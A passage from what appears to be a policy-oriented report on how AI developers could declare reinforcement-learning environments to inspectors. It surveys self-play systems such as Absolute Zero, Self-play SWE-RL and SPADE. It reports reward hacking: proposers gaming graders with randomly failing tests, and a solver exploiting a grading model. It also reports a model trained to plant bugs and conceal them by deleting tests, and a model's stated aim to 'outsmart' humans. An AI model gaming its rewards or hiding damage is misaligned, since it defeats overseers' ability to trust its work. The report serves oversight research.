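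*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even cheaper system, which generated 1,040 environments for $80 in Claude Sonnet 4.6 fees, or less than 8 cents each. This took 18 hours, compared with 2,080 hours by hand at the researchers' estimate of two hours per task. The system turns a request in ordinary language into a task, a set of tools and a scoring rule, then checks that the files are in order, that the task covers the request and that an agent could complete it. The researchers used these environments to test agents, but they also propose generating training environments that target an agent's current weaknesses.

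These environments would take less work to review than those of Agent World Model because they have more in common. They draw on 15 simulated services, such as email and a calendar, and 15 types of check. A reviewer could study those once and then read only the settings and data for each task. AutoForge, an Alibaba system (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025), also has simple grading. It compares the database at the end of an attempt with the correct final database, so there is no separate grading program to read for each task.

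An inspector can sometimes check environments against a rule without reading them. About 50 of ClawEnvKit's 1,040 tasks use a service that fetches live web pages. If a rule banned internet access during training, the inspector could find all of these tasks by searching for the service's name. Relying on a general description would be unwise, because Li and colleagues also write that each task runs in a container without internet access. Both statements could be true if the service runs outside the container, but a developer who declared only "no internet access" would give the wrong impression.

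### Inspecting a sample

When a simple search can't identify prohibited environments, an inspector could read a random sample. If a share f of the list is prohibited, each draw misses with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one prohibited item, the inspector needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For a share of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the inspector needs 299 draws.

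| Prohibited share of the list | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of environments to inspect barely depends on the length of the list. For DeepSeek's 4,417 general tasks, drawing without repeats reduces the sample from 299 to about 290, and for a list of a million it would still be 299. This is useful when environments cost a few cents each, because a developer can make the list a hundred times longer with almost no extra inspection. At the reading speed assumed above, 299 environments from Agent World Model would take about 1,480 hours, which several reviewers could complete in a few months.

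Sampling is likely to miss rare items. If only one of the 4,417 tasks were prohibited, a sample of 299 would have about a 7% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require reading 95% of the list. How much this matters depends on how many environments it takes to teach a prohibited skill. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model on ten of their environments, its performance fell sharply. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further. This suggests that a developer would need many environments to teach general tool use, so a sample would probably include some of them. But ten environments might have a different effect as part of a larger mixture, and a narrow skill might need only a few.

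The formula also holds only if the inspector recognises every prohibited item they read. If they recognise only a share r of them, the chance of missing them all becomes (1 − rf)^n. When f is 1%, an inspector who recognises half of the prohibited items would need 598 draws instead of 299. If the developer has disguised the items so well that r is zero, the inspector will find none, however many draws they make.

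Even ordinary defects are hard to recognize. Wang and colleagues had two AI models look for bugs in the same 100 environments. GPT-5.1 reported bugs in 74 of them, averaging 4.13 per environment, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported bugs in 83, averaging 2.70. An inspector might use models like these to save money, but would at least need to test them first on environments with known violations. False alarms would also add work. If a reviewer wrongly flagged 2% of permitted environments, a sample of 299 would produce about six false alarms, compared with about three real violations when f is 1%.

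Some violations might be visible only across several items. For example, an inspector would notice the coin's usual position in the video-game experiment only by comparing several levels. The inspector would also need a clear rule. A strict ban on agentic training would cover most or all of DeepSeek's general tasks, so the inspector could object after reading a few of them. Sampling is more useful under a rule that allows tool use within limits, such as a maximum number of steps.

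### A list that grows: general-agent

A sample can be no better than the list it is drawn from, and the contents of some lists change while their names stay the same. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) introduced an environment called general-agent in May 2026. An inventory could list it as a single entry, but it contained 4,504 tasks across 1,040 domains, with more than 8,000 different tools. Prime Intellect plans to add harder tasks.

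General-agent follows DeepSeek's method of starting with an easy task and making it harder. A model called the synthesizer picks a domain, such as a day spa, and writes a database, tools, an instruction, a correct solution and a grading function. The software confirms that the grading function returns 0 before the solution runs and 1 afterwards. A second model, the solver, attempts the task 20 times. The synthesizer must adjust the first task until the solver succeeds at least 80% of the time. It then writes four harder versions, with target success rates falling to 0–20% for the last.

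The harder versions have larger databases, more conditions, irrelevant tools and spelling mistakes. In one spa task, a customer wants a gentle massage. The solver often chose one whose description sounded gentle, although the database listed its pressure as medium. Prime Intellect's post gives the budget for this task as $195, but the budget in the customer's message is $200. If the grader uses $195, a model could do exactly what the customer asked and still fail. Running the correct solution would not reveal the problem if that solution cost $195 or less.

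The list is likely to grow because stronger models can already solve most of the tasks. GPT-5-mini, the solver used to set the difficulty, succeeded in about 25% of attempts at the hardest level, but the stronger GLM-5.1 succeeded in 79%. Prime Intellect plans to build new tasks from the hardest ones and test them against a stronger solver. A developer who declared "general-agent" could therefore mean the 4,504 tasks from May or a later, harder collection.

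A version number would distinguish the two if Prime Intellect changed it every time it edited a task. A hash is more reliable because it doesn't depend on Prime Intellect remembering to update it. One hash for the whole collection would show that something had changed but not what, so a better choice would be one for each task, covering the database, tools, instruction and grader. At a common size of 32 bytes each, 4,504 hashes would take up about 144 kilobytes. An inspector could compare the lists for two versions to find the new and altered tasks, and review only those.

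Hashes would also make sampling more trustworthy if the developer filed them before the inspector chose tasks at random. The developer would then hand over the files for the chosen tasks, and if it had replaced a prohibited task with a harmless one, the new file wouldn't match the filed hash. If the inspector announced the selection before receiving the hashes, the developer could alter the selected tasks and then hash them. Even hashes filed in advance wouldn't reveal a task that the developer had left off the list.

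Even if the files match, the training may differ. A model can attempt the same general-agent task by calling its functions directly or by working in a Python session on an isolated computer, where it could presumably run other code too. The entry would therefore also need a hash of the harness. The model's behaviour can also change while the files stay the same. When Prime Intellect trained a 30-billion-parameter model on general-agent for 200 steps, the average number of turns per attempt rose from about 8 to about 24. If a rule limited task length, the inspector would have to check the maximum number of turns the software allowed.

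The synthesizer wrote every task in the May version before training, so a developer could have hashed them all in advance. Prime Intellect wants future versions to train the synthesizer and solver together and add tasks during training, much as SPADE already writes new environments while it trains. A developer using such a version could still file hashes for the starting tasks, but would have to add hashes for later tasks as the synthesizer wrote them.

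## A model that sets its own problems: Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) describes a training method in which one language model writes programming problems and then learns by solving them. Prime Intellect wants to train the writer and the solver of its tasks together in future, and the *Absolute Zero* method already does this with a single model. The model is called the *proposer* when it writes a problem and the *solver* when it attempts one. People supply the instructions, the scoring rules and a Python interpreter (software that runs Python programs), but no collection of problems.

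A developer who used this method could file an inventory with one entry, "a Python interpreter". The inventory would be accurate and complete, but an inspector could not tell from it what the model had practised.

### How the loop works

Every problem involves a program p, an input i and the program's output for that input, o = p(i). The software hides one of the three, and the solver has to supply it.

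| Problem type | What the solver sees | What the solver writes | How the interpreter checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Program and input | An output | Compares it with the real output |
| Find an input | Program and output | An input | Runs the program on it and compares the outputs |
| Infer the program | Some inputs with their outputs, and a written hint | A program | Runs it on examples that include hidden ones |

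One program from the training replaces each number in a list (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0 and 4 stays the same) and adds the results. For the input [1, 2, 3], the output is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. If the solver had to find an input that gives 4, it could answer [1, 2, 3] or [4], and the interpreter would accept either.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. For the two types that need a new program, the proposer sees six earlier problems and writes a program and an input that should differ from them. For the third type, it receives an existing program and writes ten inputs and a hint.
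2. The interpreter runs the program. The software rejects the problem if the program fails, uses a banned module or gives different outputs on two runs. It stores the rest.
3. The model attempts each new problem eight times. The share of successes determines the proposer's reward.
4. The model then solves a batch of problems for the solver's reward, which is 1 for a correct answer.
5. The software updates the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

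Zhao and colleagues provided only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The untrained model wrote the rest of the starting examples.

If s is the share of successful attempts, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The reward is 0 for a problem that the solver never solves (s = 0) or always solves (s = 1), and 0.75 for one that it solves in two of eight attempts (s = 0.25). Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, because the model has little to learn from problems that are impossible or trivial for it. There are separate penalties of −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a formatting error.

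The highest possible reward is 0.875, for one success in eight attempts, but so few attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the solver's true chance of success is q, the proposer's average reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)^8, which peaks when q is about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to a q of about 0.06. A developer who declared the formula but not the number of attempts would therefore leave out how hard the problems were meant to be.

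### Results and a worrying line of reasoning

Zhao and colleagues trained several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and one of Meta's Llama models, using the same settings and 500 training steps. They tested the models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The scores below weight the two subjects equally.

| Starting model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
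| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7B coding model beat the best comparable model, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-collected problems. But on Llama, a method that used 8,500 human-collected mathematics problems scored 20.5, higher than Absolute Zero.

Most of the 7B coding model's improvement was in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, while its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6. An inspector who saw the environment listed as "a Python interpreter" would probably expect the opposite.

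Zhao and colleagues also trained the general 7B model with different versions of the method, each with parts removed. Its score fell from 46.8 to 43.8 without the problems that required inferring a program, and to 43.3 when the model practised only predicting outputs. It fell to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier problems. Training the model only as a solver lowered the score less, to 45.4.

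Zhao and colleagues report several cases of worrying reasoning, all from the Llama model. In one, which they call an "uh-oh moment", the model's stated aim at step 132 was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The example appears to come from the proposer, since the model was planning a Python function that would be extremely hard to predict. The researchers had instructed it to write a difficult intelligence test, so the remark may only exaggerate that request. Either way, an inspector would find it only by reading the model's recorded reasoning.

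### What the three problem types add to the entry

The phrase "a Python interpreter" could also describe DeepSeek's code-interpreter tasks, in which a model can run code as it works. In Absolute Zero, the solver writes one response, and the interpreter runs only afterwards to check it. A rule about tools alone might forbid DeepSeek's tasks but allow Absolute Zero's, so the entry would have to include how the model uses the interpreter.

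Adding the three problem types would answer much of this. An inspector would learn that each attempt ends after one response and that the reward depends only on whether the output, input or program is correct. People wrote the checking code, which is a few lines for each type, so the inspector could read it before training. This may be the most important information for a rule about long-running agents.

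The types reveal much less about the subject of the problems. Zhao and colleagues saw the proposer write some programs that manipulated text and others that calculated the area of a triangle. To try out a trained model, they turned a Sudoku into a find-an-input problem. Their program blanks out 51 cells of a completed grid, and the model has to supply the completed grid. A proposer could write a simulated login system that returns "True" only for an input that gets past it. Finding that input would be practice at breaking into a system, but the problem would still fit the declared type.

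The proposer's instructions narrow the range somewhat by prohibiting random numbers, dates, reading files, network requests and anything else outside the program. The software enforces only some of these rules. It rejects programs that use any of 15 listed names, but the published list omits Python's networking modules and its function for opening files. A program that read an unchanging file could apparently pass unless the computer running it blocked access, so an inspector would need to test what the interpreter can reach. Nothing restricts the proposer's written hints.

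A developer could use the prompt to restrict the subject. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a proposer only a prompt naming a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. The proposer's first sample problem was 563 + 247 − 189. By step 20, it was writing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. An inspector would learn more from "three-digit arithmetic" than from "a Python interpreter", but the proposer's reward depended only on whether the solver's answers agreed with one another, so changing the subject would not have been penalized.

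Nobody could list the problems in advance, because each one depends on the model's current weights and the problems it happens to be shown. Each training step in Absolute Zero includes 192 proposals, or 96,000 over 500 steps. The starting problems are also a poor guide to where training leads. When Zhao and colleagues started from existing LeetCode programming problems, coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point as without them.

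### Proposing is a rewarded task too

The 96,000 proposals are also attempts at a task. The proposer receives a situation (its instructions and six earlier problems), takes an action (writing a new problem) and gets a reward. This meets the definition of an environment, and half of each training batch comes from it. An inventory that listed only the solver's three problem types would therefore omit half of what the model was rewarded for.

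The proposer and solver share the same weights, so the released model keeps whatever it learned from being rewarded for writing problems that it usually failed. A developer might reply that proposing is only a way to produce training data and added just 1.4 points to the model's score, but benchmark scores measure how well the model solves problems and reveal little about what it learned from writing them. A tools-only rule might well allow the proposing task, since the proposer writes only one response, but an inspector could not decide that if the task were missing from the list.

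The entry would be unusual because the solver is part of the proposer's environment. The same proposal might earn 0.75 early in training and nothing later, once the solver always solves it. A hash of the code would not capture this change. The developer would have to declare the reward formula and the number of attempts in advance, and save the model's weights during training to show which version of the solver determined each reward.

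Some proposers also depend on data that the solver never sees. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer when training on its problem would push the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on reference problems. For coding, the reference problems are a fixed set from an outside source with known solutions, and the proposer does not see them either. They still influence what the model practises, so they belong in the inventory.

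If the proposer is a separate model, its rewards do not directly change the solver's weights. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model and trains them in turn, one to write mathematics questions and the other to answer them. The solver's inventory would need to refer to the proposer's, much as the inventories of DeepSeek's student models would need to refer to their teachers'. Compared with using an untrained proposer, training the proposer raised a 4-billion-parameter solver's mathematics score by about five points and an 8-billion-parameter solver's by about 1.6.

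### Why these loops stall or collapse

R-Zero has no interpreter to supply correct answers, so the solver answers each question ten times and the software treats the most common answer as correct. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match the most common one, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The first term is highest when half of the answers match. The solver then trains on questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match.

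The 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check samples of the answers that training treated as correct, and found that the share that were right fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. As the questions became harder, the solver was training on more of its own wrong answers.

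Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, found a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter model. Without guidance, its mathematics score peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh. When the proposer chose questions using a separate model's record of the solver's recurring errors, the score peaked later and higher, at 72.3% in the fifth round, but still fell to 71.4%.

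An interpreter removes the problem of wrong answers, as long as the software also filters the problems. Pu, Weng and colleagues tested this in *Survive or Collapse* (2026), using output-prediction problems like those in Absolute Zero. The untrained model got about 14% right. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy reached 67–71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards tested. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. When the solver was rewarded for matching the real output, the proposer filled the stock of problems with programs whose output was ambiguous, so the solver no longer learned anything useful from the reward.

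This filter would be a good item to declare because it is short, people write it before training, and the developer has a strong reason to keep it in place. An inspector would still want evidence that it worked as declared. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, although its test scores didn't fall until a much larger share got through.

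Pu and colleagues found that, even with the filter, learning plateaued because the proposer could produce only a limited number of new kinds of problem. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes how questions can differ in wording but require the same reasoning, and how a proposer can return to old kinds of question in later rounds. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the loss of variety to proposers favouring tasks that resemble the model's original training data.

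Similar limits appear when the model has tools. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to web-search agents, solvers peaked within about 50 steps, and rounds after the second brought little or no improvement. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports that self-play often stalls near a "knowledge boundary" because both roles start from the same model. A tools-only rule would be more likely to forbid these two systems than Absolute Zero, even though all three use much the same loop.

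### How far the problems can stray

These results suggest that self-written problems usually stay fairly close to what the starting model has already learned. The proposer has nothing else to draw on, and it gets no reward for a problem that the solver never solves. An inventory entry should therefore name the starting model and give the number of training steps, because both help an inspector judge what the model could have practised. For example, "A Python interpreter, three problem types, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, 500 steps" is much more informative than "A Python interpreter" alone.

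But this limit is loose, especially for a large model. A frontier model already knows a great deal about computer security and running a business, for example, so the limit would not rule out problems on either subject. The experiments above used models with at most 14 billion parameters. In R-Zero, the decline came later in larger models, and in Absolute Zero the 7B and 14B models were still improving at predicting outputs and finding inputs after 200 steps, when the 3B model had levelled off. A frontier model may therefore not stall as early.

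The problems can also keep changing after scores plateau. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes sample requests written by a 3-billion-parameter proposer at different points in training. The request after 500 rounds was about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000 it was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500 it was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. In some other runs, the exchange degenerated into nonsense, and one solver learned to answer most requests in Python because the grading model gave such answers high scores. Kuba and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding a second score for the quality of the exchange.

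Developers can also get past a plateau by giving the proposer material from outside the model, such as documents or existing code repositories. A developer could list a fixed collection of such material before training, but not the problems that the proposer then writes.

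## A model that plants bugs in listed code repositories: Self-play SWE-RL

Self-play SWE-RL (SSR) trains a language model to repair software by having it fix bugs that it planted itself. Researchers at Meta and universities released the method in December 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 under the title *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. As in Absolute Zero, one model acts as both proposer and solver, but in SSR it works on real code from outside the model. The developer supplies no tasks, only a fixed set of container images, each holding a code repository and the software needed to run it.

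A developer could list all of these images before training, and an inspector could check the list. However, the list would not include any tasks, because the model creates the bugs during training, along with some of the code that grades the repairs.

### One bug from start to finish

The proposer works in a container with a command line and a tool for editing files. Its instructions are to study the repository, break something that the existing tests cover, and delete or weaken some of the tests that would reveal the damage. It submits five files. The table shows what they might contain for an invented calendar program with 40 tests.

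| File | Purpose | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| test_files.txt | Lists the test files that count | The date tests and the reminder tests |
| test_script.sh | Runs those tests | Runs all 40 tests |
| parse_test_output.py | Turns the raw output into a list of passes and failures | Marks each of the 40 tests "passed" or "failed" |
| bug_patch.diff | Breaks the code | Deletes the leap-year rule from one file and the rule for repeating reminders from another |
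| test_patch.diff | Hides the damage | Deletes the four leap-year tests |

The training software then runs these files to check that the bug is usable:

1. It runs the script on the original code. The parser has to produce a valid result, and a minimum number of tests have to pass. In the example, all 40 do.
2. It applies the bug patch, which has to change a minimum number of code files and make a minimum number of tests fail. Here, six tests fail.
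3. It restores each changed file on its own and checks that at least one failing test passes again. Restoring the leap-year rule fixes four tests and restoring the reminder rule fixes the other two, so both changes are part of the bug.
4. It applies the test patch, which has to hide some of the failures. With the leap-year tests deleted, only two remain.

If the bug passes, the solver receives the code with both patches applied. It also receives a fixed message saying that someone is improving the project's tests and that the code does not yet pass them, followed by the changes that would restore the deleted tests. After each attempt, the software restores the original test files, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. The software then runs the proposer's script and parser. The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

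The solver can therefore see the tests it has to pass. The researchers did not observe it writing code that satisfied only those tests, but they list this as a risk. They had tried having the model describe each bug in ordinary language, but the descriptions copied the tests, made little sense or repeated the same pattern.

### What the proposer earns, and what it is told to do

The solver typically attempts each bug eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

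r = −1 if the bug fails the checks,

r = −α if s = 0 or s = 1, and

r = 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise,

with α set to 0.8. If the solver repairs the bug in two of eight attempts, s is 0.25 and the proposer earns 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55. If it succeeds six times, the proposer earns −0.35. Like the learnability reward in Absolute Zero, this formula favours bugs that the solver can repair only occasionally, but it also penalises the proposer for bugs that are merely easy.

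The reward formula had little effect, so an inspector can learn less about the bugs from it than they might expect. The researchers tried a simpler reward that ignored the solver's results and gave 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other. The full formula had only a slight, largely negligible advantage. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard.

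The instructions for creating bugs mattered more. When the researchers only asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the results were the worst. Results improved when they told the model to remove substantial pieces of code. The best version chose at random between those instructions and instructions to undo past changes recorded in the repository's history.

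People wrote these instructions before training, so a developer could declare them. An inspector could learn from them, but not from the images, that the model practises damaging software and concealing the damage. For example, the instructions forbid the proposer from leaving comments that would reveal what it has done. The researchers acknowledge that someone could misuse this ability to produce vulnerable or misleading code. An inspector who saw only "calendar program" on a list of images would have no reason to ask about this ability.

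### Bugs made from failed repairs

SSR also turns some of the solver's failures into new tasks, called higher-order bugs. Suppose the solver restores the leap-year rule in the calendar program but gives February 29 days in every year. The tests still fail, so the attempt earns −1. SSR can save this broken code and give it to the solver to repair. The new task combines whatever remains of the proposer's damage with the solver's own mistake.

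Self-play SWE-RL stops at second-order bugs because further rounds would be more likely to duplicate existing ones. A developer could declare that limit in one sentence, but could not list the second-order bugs in advance, even if it had somehow listed every bug the proposer would write. A second-order bug cannot exist until the solver has failed in a particular way, and how the solver fails depends on its weights at that moment.

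### A grader that the model helps to write

The tests that decide the solver's reward usually come from the repository, so they are already in the listed image. But the proposer chooses which tests count, and writes the script that runs them and the parser that reports the results. An inspector could read the test files before training, but not the rest of the grader.

The checks catch crude faults. A parser that marked every test as passed would fail the second check, because the bug would appear to break nothing. But the researchers also describe how a very capable proposer could, in theory, exploit the reward. If it controlled the tests, it could write one that passed at random about a quarter of the time. It would then earn close to its maximum average reward whatever the solver did, and the solver would learn nothing useful. Requiring the same code to give the same result every time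 would not prevent this, because the test could base its result on a hash of the code.

Fixed tests would not fully solve the problem either, because the proposer could put the random failure in the program itself and make the code too obscure for the solver to find it. The researchers suggest using large and varied collections of real code, and stopping self-play before the proposer drifts far from its original instructions. An inspector could confirm the first safeguard from the list of images, but would need evidence from the run to confirm the second.

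Graders written by people can be faulty too, even after careful review, as in the two benchmarks that the researchers used to evaluate SSR. Experts had screened the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems in the other benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

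To reach that estimate, OpenAI screened all 731 problems automatically, then had AI agents and five engineers examine each of the 286 suspicious ones. A developer could audit a fixed set of tasks in a similar way before training. With SSR, the audit would have to happen during or after the run, when the model would already have learned from any faulty graders.

### Results

The researchers started from a version of Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, that had not yet had its main reinforcement learning. After 150 training steps, SSR had raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which SSR's training tasks never did.

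The researchers also trained a baseline, using the same model and images but adding human data: descriptions of real problems, tests and scoring scripts. SSR scored higher than this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. Faulty benchmark problems would affect both models, so they matter less for this comparison than for the absolute scores. The researchers couldn't find out whether the advantage would last in longer runs, because training was unstable and eventually produced gibberish.

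A developer could list the tasks used in this kind of human-data training. *CWM* (2025), the report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes a set of 12,600 tasks for the original model. If SSR's advantage holds for larger models, a developer has a reason to replace such tasks with ones it can't list.

Two later projects ran their own versions of SSR and found smaller gains:

| Version of SSR | Starting model | Benchmark | Score before | Score after |
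|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, three rounds | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% | 47.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, three rounds | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-Bench Pro | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| Liang and colleagues, through Round 2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | SWE-Bench Pro | 27.7% | 29.1% |

The first two rows come from *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) and the third from *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Both projects used SSR as a baseline for their own methods, with different starting models and far less computing power than Meta's 512 processors, so their smaller gains do not contradict the original result. But they suggest that not every developer should expect a gain of 10.4 points. For comparison, OpenAI reports that the best frontier models reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro.

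### What a frozen list of bugs would cost

A developer could try to make SSR compatible with an inventory by generating all the bugs first, filing the list and then training a model to repair them. The researchers tested something close to this. They removed duplicates from the valid, solvable bugs produced in earlier self-play runs and trained a model only to repair them. Across the 1,231 problems in the two benchmarks, this model did worse than one trained with full self-play.

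The researchers attribute the difference to the lack of new bugs suited to the improving model. But the repair-only model also got no practice planting bugs, which involves finding the relevant tests and working out how the parts of a program depend on one another, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from freezing the list. A model trained only to plant bugs, however, got worse at solving the benchmark problems.

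Besides SPADE's comparison with a fixed set of environments, two studies help to estimate how much performance is lost when the environments can be listed in advance. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) used short Python functions. In one version, the proposer that wrote the bugs stayed frozen throughout training, so a developer could have run it beforehand and listed its output. Full self-play, in which the proposer also learns, repaired only 1.2 percentage points more of the test bugs on average. But the frozen version also trained on some reference bugs that full self-play did not have, so the comparison may understate the benefit of training the proposer.

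Liang and colleagues tested a much less drastic freeze. In each round, their system trains the model to imitate a teacher model's successful repairs, then selects bugs for reinforcement learning based on what the model can do by then. In one experiment, they instead used a selection made before the imitation stage. In the first round, this outdated selection included only 58% of the bugs that now met the criteria, and 15% of the bugs in it no longer met them. The model scored 28.7% instead of 30.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, and 11.3% instead of 16.0% on a test of command-line tasks. In the second round, the differences shrank to 0.7 and 1.2 points.

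Some of these differences are no larger than the usual variation between evaluation runs. The results suggest that a frozen list would put a developer at a disadvantage, probably a modest one at this scale, but none of the experiments used a frontier model.

A developer might reduce the disadvantage by filing a new list for each round. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, each method generated 12,000 checked tasks per round for three rounds. A developer that finished generating each batch before training on it could file three lists in turn. The inspector would see each list before the model trained on it, but could not see the second or third before training began. Second-order bugs would have to go on the next list.

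### What a list of images would cover

SSR's images come from a collection of more than 35,000 that Meta built for CWM. An AI agent set up some of the repositories, and a program built others by adapting the automatic test procedures already stored with the code. A developer could still list every image, because the collection was finished before SSR began.

An inspector could also verify the list easily. The Open Container Initiative, which maintains a common standard for container images, recommends checking content from an untrusted source against its hash. Hashes for all 35,000 images would take about 1.1 megabytes, and the inspector could check a random sample of images against them, as with general-agent's tasks. The list would cover all the starting code if the containers could not download more during training, which the inspector would have to check separately.

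| Item | Human-data training | SSR |
|---|---|---|
| Code and installed software | Listed images | Listed images |
| The fault to repair | A real problem, known before training | A bug that the model plants during training |
| Description of the task | An existing report from a programmer | The tests that the model deleted or weakened |
| Grader | Existing tests and scoring scripts | Existing tests chosen by the model, with its own script and parser |
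| Tasks from failed repairs | None | Created after the solver fails |

The images limit the possible bugs only loosely. A repository with 200 functions offers about 1.3 million ways to delete three of them, so 35,000 repositories of that size would allow about 46 billion such bugs. That figure excludes partial deletions, changes from the repository's history and the choice of tests to hide.

An inspector could still tell from the repository names what kinds of software the model worked on, and could, for example, search for hacking tools and ask the developer to remove them. The collection also seems to limit how much the model can learn. When Xiao and colleagues extended their SSR run to five rounds, its score on SWE-bench Verified levelled off at about 48%, which they attribute to the fixed set of repositories supplying increasingly repetitive tasks. The SSR researchers tried training on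 only 23 images, taken from the same repositories as the benchmarks. The results were no better than with a larger, unrelated collection, probably because 23 images offered too little variety.

Knowing the repositories helps less in predicting what the bugs will be like. Choi and colleagues found that ordinary self-play drifted towards bugs that were difficult but unlike those in real software. The model got better at repairing human-written bugs at first, then got worse, even though the underlying programs stayed the same. Their proposer could edit the code freely, whereas SSR instructs its proposer to remove code or reverse past changes, which may reduce this drift.

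As with the BrowseComp questions, the list would also not show whether the model gives a single answer or works through many steps, which is the most important fact for a tools-only rule. SSR has the model explore, edit and test a program on its own. It uses essentially the same tools as *CWM*, whose software tasks allowed up to 128 turns per attempt, so a strict ban on agentic training would probably forbid it. An inspector could establish this before training from the harness and the instructions, without seeing any of the bugs.

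The systems that build on SSR have further inputs that a list of images would omit. Liang and colleagues rely on their teacher model. Xiao and colleagues use a second model to summarise the solver's past mistakes. They also use a fixed set of trusted problems to set the proposer's reward, as CompassPlay does. Choi and colleagues reward bugs that resemble those in a reference collection. When that collection contained only human-written bugs, the model repaired 67.5% of the human-written test bugs but 11.0% of those from the language model gpt-oss-20b. With a collection of bugs from language models, the figures were 65.4% and 17.3%. A developer could declare the teacher, the trusted problems and the reference bugs before training, because they stay fixed, but not the summaries, which depend on what the solver gets wrong.

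## A model that writes whole environments as it trains: SPADE

In Self-play SWE-RL, the model plants new bugs in existing programs, so a developer can at least list the programs before training. Researchers at the University of Washington, Stanford and several other universities released SPADE (Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments) in August 2026. In SPADE, one language model writes complete environments in Python, without existing programs to start from, and learns by playing them. Each environment has its own situation, rules and grader.

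A developer using SPADE could declare the model's instructions, the documents it draws on and the checks each environment has to pass, but could not list any of the environments in advance, because the model writes them all during training.

### How the model makes and uses an environment

Liu and colleagues call the proposer the Environment Designer, here shortened to the designer. It shares its weights with the solver, as in Absolute Zero. When SPADE trains on games, it repeats these steps:

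1. The software gives the designer a skill to test (such as spatial reasoning), a document, and some earlier environments that earned good scores. The designer writes a program of about 320 lines with the usual reset and step functions.
2. The software starts the program and tries a few actions. If the program crashes, the designer gets up to five attempts to produce one that works.
3. In a separate request, the same model reads the program and writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint can explain the main idea and the answer format, but the instructions forbid giving away the exact answer.
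4. The solver, which never sees the code, plays 16 games with the hint and 16 without it. Each game lasts at most 25 turns.
5. The solver plays three more rounds of 16 games without the hint, and learns from its rewards.
6. The software rewards the designer, deletes the whole set of environments and asks for new ones.

Unlike in Absolute Zero, the model also writes the grader, which is part of the step function. The check in the second step shows only that a program runs. About 85% of the programs ran as written, and the software could automatically repair the most common fault in the rest, a misplaced bracket.

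SPADE can also produce environments for tool use. The designer invents a service, such as a bank or a help desk, along with its tools and three to five instructions from a customer, which arrive one at a time. The solver gets a reward only if it completes all the instructions. Tool-use environments must pass two further checks. The first tests whether the success conditions cause errors when the environment starts. In the second, a language model looks for tasks that are impossible or already complete.

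### What the designer earns

The designer's reward depends partly on how much the hint helps. For an environment e with hint h, the *hint-based regret* is

r(e) = R(e | h) − R(e)

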